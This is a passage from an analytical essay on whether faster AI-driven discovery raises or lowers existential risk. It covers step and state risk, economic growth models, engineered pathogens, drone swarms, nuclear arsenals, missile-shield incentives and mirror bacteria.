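Suppose the conjecture holds, and humanity has 300 major discoveries left to make, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of ruin. (These numbers are invented.) The chance of getting through all of them is 0.999^300, or about 74 per cent, so the chance of ruin is about 26 per cent. That result depends on the number of discoveries and not on how long they take, so it would be the same whether humanity made one a year for 300 years or ten a year for 30 years. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion from 2019, made this point about Bostrom's urn: faster growth means drawing the balls sooner, but it doesn't change the chance that one of them is black.

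Other risks depend on the number of years that pass. An asteroid strike or a war between nuclear powers could happen in any year. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calls these state risks, because they grow with the time humanity spends in a vulnerable state. He distinguishes them from step risks, which humanity incurs once, by making a transition. The risk attached to each of the 300 discoveries is a step risk.

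A state risk of 0.1 per cent a year adds up to about 26 per cent over 300 years. If humanity could make the same progress in 30 years and be safe afterwards, the total would be about 3 per cent.

| Chance of ruin | 300 discoveries in 300 years | 300 discoveries in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Step risk only (0.1% per discovery) | 26% | 26% |
| State risk only (0.1% per year) | 26% | 3% |
| Both | 45% | 28% |

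So faster discovery doesn't change the step risk, but it greatly reduces the state risk. On these numbers, a tenfold acceleration cuts the total danger by more than a third.

The timing may matter even if the total danger doesn't change. During the first 30 years, the step risk is 3 per cent on the slow path and 26 per cent on the fast one. On the fast path, people alive today would bear much more of the danger, and a catastrophe could come centuries earlier.

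The result for step risk also assumes that the number of discoveries stays at 300. If Nielsen is right that exploration never finishes, faster research may increase the number of discoveries as well as bring them sooner. With 3,000 discoveries at the same risk, the chance of ruin would be 95 per cent. The other assumption is that each discovery is no more dangerous when many arrive close together, and much of the disagreement about speed is about whether that is true.

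### Superintelligence before the other dangers

In 2003, Bostrom argued for building superintelligence before nanotechnology. His 2014 book develops this idea about the order of arrival, and *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) quantifies it, using numbers mostly from the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020).

Ord's estimates for state risks are small. He gives nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage each about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing existential catastrophe per century, and all natural risks together about 1 in 10,000. McAleese puts the total for state risks at about 0.003 per cent a year. The step risks are much larger. For this century, Ord estimates 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen dangers of human origin and 1 in 50 for other human-made dangers, or about 8 per cent together. He puts the risk from AI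 itself at 10 per cent.

McAleese's main objection to hurrying is that it leaves less time to solve alignment. If we assume alignment, that objection disappears, and the case for developing superintelligence first looks better than McAleese thought. But he also claims that an aligned superintelligence "would be powerful enough to eliminate all further risks" simply because it is superintelligent. That doesn't follow, because some hazards may have no defence, and a protector may lack the authority to use the defences that exist.

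If the completion conjecture is true, humanity will still develop synthetic biology and nanotechnology even if it builds a superintelligence first, only sooner and with better advice. The argument therefore depends on whether the advice makes each step safer. In the invented example, if a protector cut the risk per discovery from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent, the total over 300 discoveries would fall from 26 to 3 per cent. If haste instead doubled the risk per discovery to 0.2 per cent, the total would rise to 45 per cent.

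By comparison, the time saved would avoid little risk on Ord's figures. A state risk of 0.003 per cent a year adds up to about 0.9 per cent over 300 years and 0.09 per cent over 30, so a tenfold acceleration would avoid about 0.8 percentage points of risk. A one-point increase in step risk would more than cancel that.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, is more worried about waiting. He thinks existential risk without superintelligence "looks set to increase" as other powerful technologies emerge, and that an aligned superintelligence could advise on the likely results of large decisions, help states avoid war and counter new bioweapons. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, who is also in danger without the operation, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

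In the same paper, Bostrom acknowledges that the world may become more dangerous on the way to superintelligence. AI systems just short of general human ability could spread the means to make bioweapons, run swarms of armed drones, destabilize politics or raise the stakes between states enough to start a major war. He thinks that if death rates change sharply around that time, they are more likely to rise than fall, and he takes this as a reason to keep any pause short once such systems exist. That is sensible if the finished superintelligence ends the danger, but he is also conceding that AI can spread dangerous abilities before it helps protect against them. His calculations concern the life expectancy of people now alive, so they don't show whether humanity's total risk of extinction goes up or down.

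Bostrom also summarizes a simple timing model by Binder (2021), in which the best time to launch superintelligence is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the background hazard rate. The same rule could apply to any dangerous step that a protector can postpone. If the background hazard is really 0.003 per cent a year, waiting would be worthwhile as long as another year of preparation raised the chance of surviving the step by more than that very small amount. However, the rule does not help if the protector can delay only its own research.

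### Growth models of existential risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, make the most careful case that speed reduces risk. They begin with state risk. In their simplest model the yearly hazard δ depends only on the level of technology A, and

total hazard = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ δ(A) ÷ (dA/dt) dA

chance of survival = e^(−total hazard)

The second integral adds up the hazard over levels of technology instead of years. Each level contributes its yearly hazard multiplied by the time humanity spends at that level. Faster progress shortens that time, so it reduces the total, even if technology becomes more dangerous for a while.

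This works only if the total is finite, which requires the yearly hazard to fall towards zero eventually. If the total is infinite, catastrophe is eventually certain and a temporary acceleration doesn't change that, though a permanent one can sometimes make the total finite. In this model, a civilization that stagnates will eventually suffer a catastrophe, because its yearly hazard stays constant instead of falling. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to 1924. Life might be safer at first, but humanity would have to go through the past century's nuclear standoffs and biotechnological hazards again, and enough repetitions would presumably end in catastrophe.

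The simplest model gives no reason to think that the hazard will ever fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner who can give up some consumption for safety:

consumption = A × x

yearly hazard = constant × A^α × x^β

Here x is the share of possible consumption that people keep. The exponent α measures how quickly technology adds danger, and β measures how strongly sacrifices reduce it. Early on, people are poor and value extra consumption highly, so the planner sacrifices nothing and the hazard rises. Later, extra consumption matters less and the future is worth more, so the planner gives up a growing share of consumption and the hazard falls. This rise and fall is called an "existential risk Kuznets curve", by analogy with the curve economists use to describe how pollution rises and then falls as countries become richer.

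The hazard has to fall fast enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving indefinitely. In the model, this happens only if each doubling of consumption adds less to well-being than the doubling before it, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider realistic. They run a simulation that starts in about 1949, set so that the hazard is about 0.1 per cent a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years. In it, the chance of surviving from today onwards is about 65 per cent, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

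Skipping a decade of danger reduces total risk only modestly, and the size of the reduction depends on the starting figure of 0.1 per cent a year. At McAleese's figure for state risk, which is about thirty times lower, the reduction would be only about 0.03 percentage points.

For step risk, which they call transition risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume the hazard rises with the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. If nobody responds with safety measures, a uniform acceleration multiplies the total hazard by the speed-up raised to the power ζ − 1. When ζ is 1, speed doesn't change the total, as with the 300 discoveries. The economist Charles Jones's "Russian roulette" model has this property.

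The result depends heavily on ζ. With ζ = 1.5, a tenfold acceleration multiplies the total hazard by about 3.2, raising the chance of ruin in the earlier example from 26 per cent to 61 per cent. With ζ = 0.5, the chance falls to 9 per cent. A value above 1 means that running experiments simultaneously is more dangerous than running the same experiments in sequence, perhaps because nobody has time to learn from one before starting the next. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the formula mainly for its simplicity and don't estimate ζ.

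Faster discovery looks safer when policy responds well. Once the planner has begun to sacrifice consumption, a brief acceleration reduces total danger as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), where γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With the β of 2 and γ of 1.5 from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the limit rises from 1 to 5. It rises partly because in the model one safety effort can cover many experiments at once. Testing wastewater for new diseases works like that, but protective equipment doesn't, since every laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the model "in no sense a thorough study" of the question.

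Stopping completely is the safest course for step risk, because humanity then never takes the remaining steps, but for state risk it makes catastrophe certain. The real world has both kinds of risk, so the models can't show whether faster growth is safer in general. The revised *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". Faster growth raises consumption and lowers risk until it reaches that rate, after which more consumption comes with more risk. Technology grows by 2 per cent a year in the simulation from 2024, so a tenfold acceleration would mean 20 per cent a year, which could fall on either side of that rate.

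### Whether the danger ever ends

Faster discovery reduces state risk only if there is a safer future to reach sooner. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that there is. According to *Summary: High Risk, Low Reward*, which describes his paper on the subject, he considers Aschenbrenner's model the best argument that humanity is in a temporary "time of perils". But he objects that the model ties existential risk to consumption, while the most worrying risks plausibly come from the growth of technology. If so, getting richer gives us no strong reason to expect safety.

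Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that Thorstad was criticizing an earlier draft. In the 2024 model, technology adds danger directly. This answers the objection as stated, but the model still assumes that β is larger than α, which means that if people held their consumption steady and put everything they gained from new technology into safety, the hazard would fall. This seems reasonable for pandemics, where money buys surveillance and vaccines. It may be false for a black ball against which no affordable protection exists. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that if β is not larger than α, humanity can't avoid catastrophe without giving up consumption altogether, and speed makes no difference. An early draft of *Existential Risk and Growth* contained a similar case, in which danger grows too quickly with the size of the economy and research brings rapidly diminishing returns.

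Another doubt is whether states spend as an ideal planner would. A participant in the 2019 discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objected that states may spend on war and dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. In that case growth gives them more money for weapons as well as for safety, which is the same problem as in Bostrom's Type-2a vulnerabilities. Actual spending doesn't look like an ideal planner's either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million on specifically reducing existential risk in 2020, roughly a millionth of its output. They think this greatly understates the true effort, since it leaves out regulation and work against smaller disasters. But they also cite Shulman and Thornley's argument that governments do far less than even a short-sighted calculation would justify.

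*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models the case in which nobody acts to reduce the risk. In an economy run by transformative AI, the yearly extinction hazard rises in proportion to the logarithm of consumption. If consumption starts at 1 and grows at a constant rate g, its logarithm after t years is gt, and the total hazard by then is proportional to gt²/2. Doubling the growth rate therefore doubles the total hazard by any given date. But society also reaches any given level of consumption in half the time, which halves the total hazard up to that level. Whether faster growth looks dangerous or safe therefore depends on whether the hazard is added up over a fixed period, such as the next fifty years, or until society reaches a certain level of wealth. Extinction eventually follows at either growth rate, because the hazard never falls.

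If Thorstad is right, speed probably can't save humanity in the long run, but it could still bring the end closer. Likewise, in the version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model where lasting survival is impossible, a civilization that stagnates at a low and fairly safe level of technology may last much longer, on average, than one that hurries to a more dangerous level and stays there.

### When speed adds danger

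An example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper shows how acceleration could turn a good chance of survival into none. The yearly hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor. After t years, technology has grown as (1 + t)^k, and the safety factor has fallen as 1/(1 + t)² because policies and tools improve with time, regardless of how fast technology advances.

With k = 0.5, the total hazard over all future time is 2, which leaves a 14 per cent chance of survival. With k = 1.5, the chance is zero. In both cases, protection improves at the same rate and the yearly hazard falls for ever, but with k = 1.5 it falls too slowly for the total to stay finite.

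Nielsen expects superintelligence to create roughly this situation. Many defences need a coordinated response from the whole of society, and he points out that such responses move only as fast as institutions change. Jones's model gives another reason for concern. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that growth in this model competes with safety for the resources that go into invention, though it isn't harmful in itself. Plentiful AI researchers would ease the competition for inventors more than the competition for laboratories, factories and the attention of governments.

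Trammell and Aschenbrenner's favourable result for state risk applies only when everything that affects the hazard speeds up together. AI will probably speed up some fields much more than others. A weapon that someone can design on a computer might then arrive before a vaccine that has to go through trials, even if the vaccine would have come first at the old pace. The order could also change for the better, as when AI finds and repairs software flaws before anyone exploits them. Differential technological development is the deliberate attempt to bring about such improvements.

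Advocates of rapid progress can fairly reply to the simple urn model that inventions aren't independent. A vaccine can make an engineered virus much less dangerous, so drawing one ball may change the colour of another. If the antidote comes twenty discoveries after the hazard, humanity waits twenty years for it at one discovery a year, but two years at ten a year. Making many discoveries at once also helps a little. Suppose one hazard and its antidote are placed at random among 300 inventions. If people draw one invention at a time, the hazard comes first half the time. If they draw ten at a time, the hazard and antidote arrive together 3 per cent of the time, and the hazard comes first 48.5 per cent of the time.

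A vaccine protects nobody until someone has made and distributed it. An attacker may need to use a weapon only once, in one place, while a defence may have to work everywhere. Faster discovery therefore helps if defences reach people proportionally faster, and it can help even if deployment speeds up somewhat less than discovery.

Suppose each of the 300 discoveries exposes the world to a 0.1 per cent yearly risk until a defence is in place. If humanity makes one discovery a year and each defence takes a year, the total chance of ruin is again about 26 per cent. If discovery runs ten times as fast and defences also take a tenth of the time, the total falls to 3 per cent. If discovery runs ten times as fast but each defence still takes a year, and people can work on any number of defences at once, the total stays at 26 per cent, because each discovery exposes the world for as long as before.

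Speed increases the total danger from the same set of discoveries only if protection falls further behind than that, so that each hazard stays open longer than it would have at the old pace or becomes more dangerous while it is open. This could happen if defences have to wait their turn to be put in place. Suppose governments can put only one new defence in place each year, however many the protector designs, while ten new hazards arrive. After ten years about 90 hazards are still open, and the chance that a hazard has already ended civilization is about 36 per cent. Twenty years later, when the last discovery is made, that chance is about 98 per cent.

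## New weapons

Building most weapons takes materials, factories or trained people as well as knowledge. Superintelligence would make the knowledge easy to obtain. The danger of a new weapon would then depend on what else its makers need, and on whether it could kill everyone rather than a very large number of people.

### Engineered viruses

Nielsen argues that deep knowledge of nature can be used for both good and harm. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but it also helped lead to nuclear weapons, and he doubts that we could have had the benefits without the weapons.

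The connection between helpful and harmful uses is even closer in biology. A predictive model takes a genetic sequence and estimates some property of the result, such as how well a protein works. A designer scores many sequences with the model and keeps those with the highest or lowest scores, depending on the goal. Someone developing a vaccine may look for changes that make a virus harmless, and a model that predicts those changes well may also predict changes that make the virus more harmful.

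In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that an AI model had designed complete, working virus genomes. The viruses infect only bacteria, and the researchers hope such viruses will help treat antibiotic-resistant infections. Of about 300 designs they tested, 16 worked. The model's developers had excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants from its training data so that it would be bad at designing them. The genomes were tiny and based on a well-studied natural virus, so the result is a long way from designing a disease. The failure rate also shows that in 2025 designers still needed laboratory tests to find out which designs worked.

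Biological weapons require skilled people and a laboratory, but far less industry than nuclear weapons. In the past, a lack of skill has held back people who wanted to cause an apocalypse. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with scientific training, and ran chemical and biological weapons programmes. Its attacks killed dozens of people, although police found enough nerve agent to kill over four million, according to the historian Charles Townshend, cited by Nielsen.

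A capable AI could supply some of the missing skill. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025), of the research organization RAND, warned the US Senate that AI might act as a "malicious mentor" that explains each step to a non-expert. Mitre added that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is not the same as building it, though AI agents may also take over some of the practical tasks. A protector would presumably refuse to be such a mentor. But it may have to share what it learns about biology before doctors can use its cures, and other AI systems could then learn it too. Nielsen points out that people can cheaply retrain an openly available model to remove its restrictions.

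States have less reason than a cult to use a biological weapon. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) discusses how AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as people would affect war and peace. One contributor, the political scientist James Fearon, worries more about individuals, small groups and laboratory accidents than about governments, because governments fear retaliation and can't easily keep a disease they release from infecting their own people.

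Even a terrible pandemic might not be an existential catastrophe. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of all Europeans, and Europe recovered. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that synthetic pathogens could be far worse, and that without extensive preparation a single release could kill most people on Earth. A disease that killed 99 per cent of humanity would leave about 80 million people, and one that killed 99.9 per cent would leave about eight million, which is within the range of estimates for the world's population when farming began.

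To cause extinction directly, a disease would have to reach and destroy practically every separate group of people. If 1,000 isolated communities each had an independent one per cent chance of escaping, the probability that all of them die would be 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If they would all escape or all die together, the probability would be 99 per cent. The risk of extinction therefore depends much more on whether the last survivors share a weakness than on the average death rate. A virus also needs living hosts, so it spreads less easily as people die or keep apart. Mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules, may not have this limitation.

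The survivors would then face failing infrastructure and perhaps war, which Nielsen thinks could kill many more. A pandemic could still be existential if it left too few people to rebuild. But it seems less likely than Bostrom's easy nukes to cause an endless cycle of collapse, because a collapse that deep would also destroy the laboratories needed to make another virus.

### Drone swarms

A swarm of small drones would take much more industrial capacity to build. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that one deadly, autonomous, insect-sized drone for every person on Earth could fit inside a large aircraft hangar, so somebody might be able to build them quickly and in secret.

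The drone calculation allows each drone a space of 4 × 4 × 2 cm but mistakenly gives this as 16 cubic centimetres instead of 32. Ten billion drones would therefore fill 320,000 cubic metres, while the hangar in the example, which measures 76 × 180 × 19 metres, holds about 260,000. The hangar would still hold around eight billion drones packed without gaps, nearly one for each person alive, so the mistake makes little difference to the claim.

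However, the drones would be harder to make than to store. If each weighed ten grams, ten billion would weigh 100,000 tonnes, about as much as a large aircraft carrier. The world makes a little over a billion smartphones a year. If a drone were as hard to make as a phone, ten billion would take all the world's phone factories about eight years, so they could not be made quickly or secretly.

Range is another problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an agile robot the size of a bumblebee as evidence that such machines are possible, but it got its power through a wire. A drone that can fly for 20 minutes at five metres a second gets six kilometres from its starting point. An attacker would need well over a million launch sites across the inhabited continents to bring everyone within range. Each drone would then have to find a person, often indoors, using a sensor and a computer that run on the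 same tiny battery. Controlling the drones by radio would save power, but defenders could jam the signal.

At present, only a state or a very large company could attempt anything like this. Automated factories might let more groups try, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think that a company at the technological frontier could one day build an automated army from scratch. Such an army could massacre a city or seize a country. Extinction is much less likely, because drones don't spread by themselves as a disease does, and the few people who control that much industry would normally want at least themselves and their supporters to live.

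### Larger nuclear arsenals

Nuclear weapons could become more dangerous without new discoveries in physics if states built many more of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the destructive power of the world's explosives grew ten-thousandfold between 1925 and its peak in the 1980s. They expect AI and robots to cause an "industrial explosion", in which automated factories build more factories without needing human workers.

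MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine factories that can each build a copy of themselves in two years. Three-quarters of them do so while the rest make other goods, so the number of factories grows 1.75-fold every two years and doubles about every two and a half. Ten doublings would take about 25 years and multiply industry about a thousandfold. They think the doubling time could fall to months.

If states expanded their arsenals in proportion to an economy a thousand times larger, today's roughly 12,000 warheads would become 12 million. Each would need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, for a total of tens of thousands of tonnes, and the world now has less than 2,000 tonnes. Producing the rest would require an enormous programme of mining and processing, which an economy of that size could presumably support.

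Economic growth would make a huge nuclear arsenal affordable, but states would still need a reason to build one, such as to overwhelm a rival's new missile shield. Since 1986 the world economy has more than doubled, while the number of nuclear warheads has fallen by over 80 per cent.

Whether a larger arsenal could kill everyone depends mainly on nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a catastrophic nuclear winter is unlikely even after a full-scale war with today's arsenals, but much more likely if arsenals were orders of magnitude bigger. They cite one estimate for today's arsenals, and other estimates are much more pessimistic. Lili Xia and colleagues calculated in 2022 that more than five billion people could starve after a war between the United States and Russia in which 4,400 warheads exploded, though in their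 model a few countries, such as Australia, could still feed their people. Their result also depends on a great deal of smoke reaching the upper atmosphere. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a smaller war in 2018 and found that much less smoke got there than earlier studies had assumed.

Neither study predicts extinction. A thousand times as many warheads wouldn't produce a thousand times as much smoke, because the smoke comes from burning cities. The world has roughly 10,000 towns and cities with at least 50,000 people, and already has more than one warhead for each of them. Radioactive fallout has no such limit, since twice as many similar explosions produce about twice as much of it. A vastly larger arsenal could therefore threaten places that a war today would spare. But to claim that it could cause extinction is to extrapolate far beyond the wars these researchers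 modelled.

Cheaper fissile material might be more dangerous than a larger arsenal. Nielsen reports that Ted Taylor, a leading American nuclear weapons designer, believed that simple bombs were possible. Nielsen suggests that nobody has built one because fissile material is so hard to get. If it were easier to get, the world would be closer to Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario. Nielsen fears that even a small attack by a rogue group could then escalate into a war between major powers.

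### Shields and first strikes

New technology can also create what Bostrom calls a Type-2a vulnerability by giving states that want to survive a reason to use the weapons they already have. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of effective missile defence, which could let a state launch a nuclear attack without fearing retaliation.

A missile shield gives its owner a reason to attack first. Suppose a country's enemy has 1,000 warheads, and the country's shield stops 90 per cent of those fired. If the enemy attacks first with all of them, 100 get through. If the country attacks first and destroys 90 per cent of the enemy's warheads before launch, the enemy has only 100 left to fire back, and ten get through. The enemy can work this out and may attack before the shield is ready.

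Whether it does so depends on what it believes. Say that the enemy's leaders see a probability *w* that war today would destroy their country. If they wait, there is a probability *q* that the shield gets finished, and a probability *r* that a rival with a finished shield would destroy them. Attacking now looks safer if

*w* < *q* × *r*

With *w* at 30 per cent and *r* at 80 per cent, leaders who put *q* at 20 per cent see a 16 per cent risk in waiting, so they hold back. If a spy convinces them that *q* is 50 per cent, their estimate of that risk rises to 40 per cent and they attack, even though the spy might be wrong and the shield might be impossible to build.

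In his testimony, Mitre puts surprises of this kind first among five problems. He warns that AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon" that gives its first owner a decisive advantage. His example is an AI so good at finding holes in an enemy's computer defences that a single cyberattack leaves the enemy unable to respond in kind. He also suggests, in line with the calculation above, that perceptions could matter as much as the technology, because states that misjudge a rival's capabilities might strike pre-emptively or build up their arms.

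In reply to Mitre's list, Fearon argues that AGI, a term he extends to include superintelligence, is unlikely to free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores of weapons all at once. Thousands of steps would have to work the first time, and nobody could rehearse the whole attack. If a strike had 1,000 essential steps and each had an independent 99.9 per cent chance of working, the strike would have about a 37 per cent chance of success.

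The defender could make a disarming strike even harder by adding decoys or choosing some of its moves at random. Fearon notes that even a superintelligence can't predict a general's coin toss without information it lacks. He thinks a perfect shield is even less likely than a disarming strike, because attackers can change a missile's path, use decoys or deliver bombs by other means. The main exception he allows is highly effective mind control, and he suspects nuclear weapons would be among the lesser problems in a world with that technology.

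Fearon's argument is persuasive about premeditated attacks, since a government would be staking its survival on an estimate it couldn't test. It is less reassuring about wars that begin in a crisis, when he accepts that better first-strike technology could make each side more afraid of the other. He also expects threatened states to respond with more weapons, with bombs hidden near their targets, or in an emergency with missiles that need no further contact after launch, though he admits the missiles would be dangerous. These responses would preserve deterrence but make a war that started by mistake harder to stop, so a shield could increase the danger even if it never worked.

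Other RAND papers deal with the rivalry that such fears create. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between careful and accelerated development. If the advantage of being first is large enough, both accelerate, and neither can gain by slowing down alone, although both might be better off if they slowed down together. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a similar game between the United States and China, in which they sabotage each other even though cooperation would bring more growth. Adding wonder weapons or the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation becomes possible when Root includes dangers that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misuse and the spread of weapons.

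Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, blame the race on the expectation that whoever gets AGI first will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to prepare to survive a rival's breakthrough by making its AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter new weapons. This would lower *r* in the inequality above and so reduce the pressure to attack early.

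In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether a faster AI race would be safer. Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period in which no state knows how capable its rivals' AI is, so a faster and more open race could make war less likely. Brundage thinks haste leads developers to cut corners, and that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it believed a rival was about to neutralize its nuclear deterrent. Kreps's argument is strongest if the uncertainty ends when AGI arrives. But if superintelligence kept producing new weapons, each one could start another period of uncertainty.

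Aligned AI might also help rivals trust each other. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that two nations could verifiably limit their automated militaries to what a treaty allows, so that neither could break it. They note that the same technology could let a state bind itself irrevocably to retaliate if attacked. That would deter attacks but leave no way to stop retaliation triggered by a false alarm.

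### How long new weapons take to matter

Many new weapons made little difference at first. The British army had 49 tanks when it first used them in battle, in September 1916, and many broke down. It didn't use tanks in large numbers with suitable tactics until November 1917. At the end of 1946, more than a year after Hiroshima, the United States had about nine atomic bombs.

Fearon expects ideas from AGI to meet similar delays. If an AGI worked out how to make drone swarms fight extremely well, someone would still have to build the factories and make thousands of small decisions about production. The armed forces would then have to learn to use the drones, which would take thousands more decisions by people who have different goals and don't share all their information. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point makes the same point about aircraft and missiles. An AI may design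 one quickly, but a manufacturer still has to rebuild assembly lines, find raw materials and hire skilled workers. Even Mitre, who warns of wonder weapons, says that in military history those who can adopt a technology have fared better than those who merely invent it.

These delays give rivals time to notice a new weapon and copy or counter it, which makes a sudden and lasting advantage less likely. The argument is strong for drones and warheads but weaker for cyberweapons, because their owner can copy them in seconds and may need no soldiers to use them. Fearon thinks cyberweapons might even discourage war a little, since commanders who can't be sure their own systems are free of intruders will hesitate to start a complicated operation. He adds that this holds only if both sides are about equally good at cyberwarfare, and that one side with a large lead could gain a great deal, at least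 for a while.

Automation could also shorten the delays in producing physical weapons. If the number of factories could double within months and AI systems could operate the weapons, a state could expand production quickly and train new units by copying software. A government would still have to decide what to build, but a ruler who commanded both the factories and the army would need fewer people to agree.

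## Self-replicating organisms and machines

An army that wants ten thousand drones has to build every one, but people have to make only the first self-replicating organism or machine. It uses energy and materials from its surroundings to copy itself, and the copies do the same. A tiny release can grow enormous without further human effort, so a laboratory accident could do as much harm as a deliberate attack.

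Suppose a gram of some replicator escapes and its mass doubles every day. It reaches about a kilogram after 10 days, a tonne after 20, and 10^15 kilograms after 60, which is roughly the mass of carbon in all living things. If people notice the replicator when it reaches a tonne, they have 40 days to stop it before it reaches that mass, or 40 weeks if it doubles every week instead.

Detecting a replicator at a kilogram instead of a tonne requires instruments a thousand times as sensitive, but gives defenders only ten more doubling times to respond. If they destroy 99.9 per cent of it, the rest grows back to its original mass in ten doublings. To eliminate it, they have to destroy it faster than it grows, everywhere, until none is left.

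No real replicator could sustain exponential growth for long. Some bacteria double every 20 minutes in good conditions, and at that rate a gram of them would reach 10^15 kilograms in 20 hours, but they would run out of food long before then. A replicator also needs energy and materials to build copies, and the scarcest necessary element limits how fast it can grow. Its waste heat could eventually cook whatever it feeds on. A colony that has eaten everything at its centre can grow only at its edge, so each doubling takes longer than the last. Other organisms also eat or infect ordinary microbes. How dangerous a replicator is depends on how much harm it can do before one of these limits stops it.

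### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. All known life builds its DNA and RNA from "right-handed" units and its proteins from "left-handed" ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of every such molecule. Nobody has made one, and evolution couldn't produce one from existing life, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse all these molecules at once.

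On its own, a mirror bacterium would function just like an ordinary one. But organisms recognize, digest and attack each other with molecules that have to fit together. *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, December 2024) argued that many of these interactions would fail between mirror bacteria and other life. For example, the immune system learns to make antibodies partly by cutting up an invader's proteins and displaying the pieces. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist cutting and don't reliably trigger antibodies.

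Small numbers of bacteria regularly get into the body through the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy immune system clears them. Mirror bacteria might get in the same way and then multiply unchecked. Because they might not need adaptations to a particular host, a single strain could perhaps infect people, farm animals and crops. They would also face fewer natural threats outside the body. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria couldn't infect them, many predators might be unable to digest them, and most antibiotics that rival microbes produce might not work on them.

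The main natural limit on mirror bacteria would be food, since they couldn't use many of the nutrients that other bacteria eat. But some nutrients have no handedness, and Adamala and colleagues think these are plentiful enough to sustain mirror bacteria in many environments, including inside hosts. They accept that the poorer diet would be a disadvantage but think the lack of predators might outweigh it. This seems the least certain part of the argument, because the evidence comes from mirror molecules and natural microbes, and testing how a mirror bacterium competes in real soil would require making one.

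Adamala and colleagues couldn't rule out that mirror bacteria would spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that the organisms would be safe. Laboratory safeguards don't change this conclusion. Scientists could design a mirror bacterium to depend on a substance that doesn't occur in nature, but it might evolve to survive without the substance, and other people could remove the safeguard fairly easily once the bacterium existed.

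They also do not expect treatments to be enough. Mirror antibiotics and resistant crops might protect some people and some fields, but nobody could deploy them throughout the world's soils, forests and wild animals. A protector with automated factories could do more than today's governments, but it would still have to treat most of the living world.

Mirror bacteria could be worse than an engineered virus that kills the same number of people, because they might stay in the soil and water and infect survivors for generations. Extinction wouldn't necessarily follow, though, because some people might survive by living and growing food in sealed buildings if they had prepared in time.

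### The response to the warning

Some of the people who warned about mirror life had wanted to make it themselves. Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* reports that the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala had worked towards mirror cells before she changed her mind. *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, a 2026 magazine article, reports that many researchers who had attended a 2019 US National Science Foundation meeting on the subject had also changed their minds by 2024. Some of those who gave the warning helped to found the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit.

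Giving up work on mirror bacteria was easier than giving up most other research in biology would be. Mirror molecules may make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make them without mirror bacteria. Adamala and colleagues therefore recommend no new restrictions on most research into mirror molecules. In a brief cited by the United Nations University (UNU), the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board likewise considers the risks of mirror molecules low and those of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high".

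John Glass, another of the scientists behind the 2024 warning, says "pretty much everyone" agrees that creating mirror life is a very bad idea, but there is still disagreement about what to do. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, writes that preventing it is proving harder than one might think. One difficulty is that some of the tools needed for mirror life also have good uses.

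In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary promises from scientists and funders, followed by national or international rules on the key enabling technologies.

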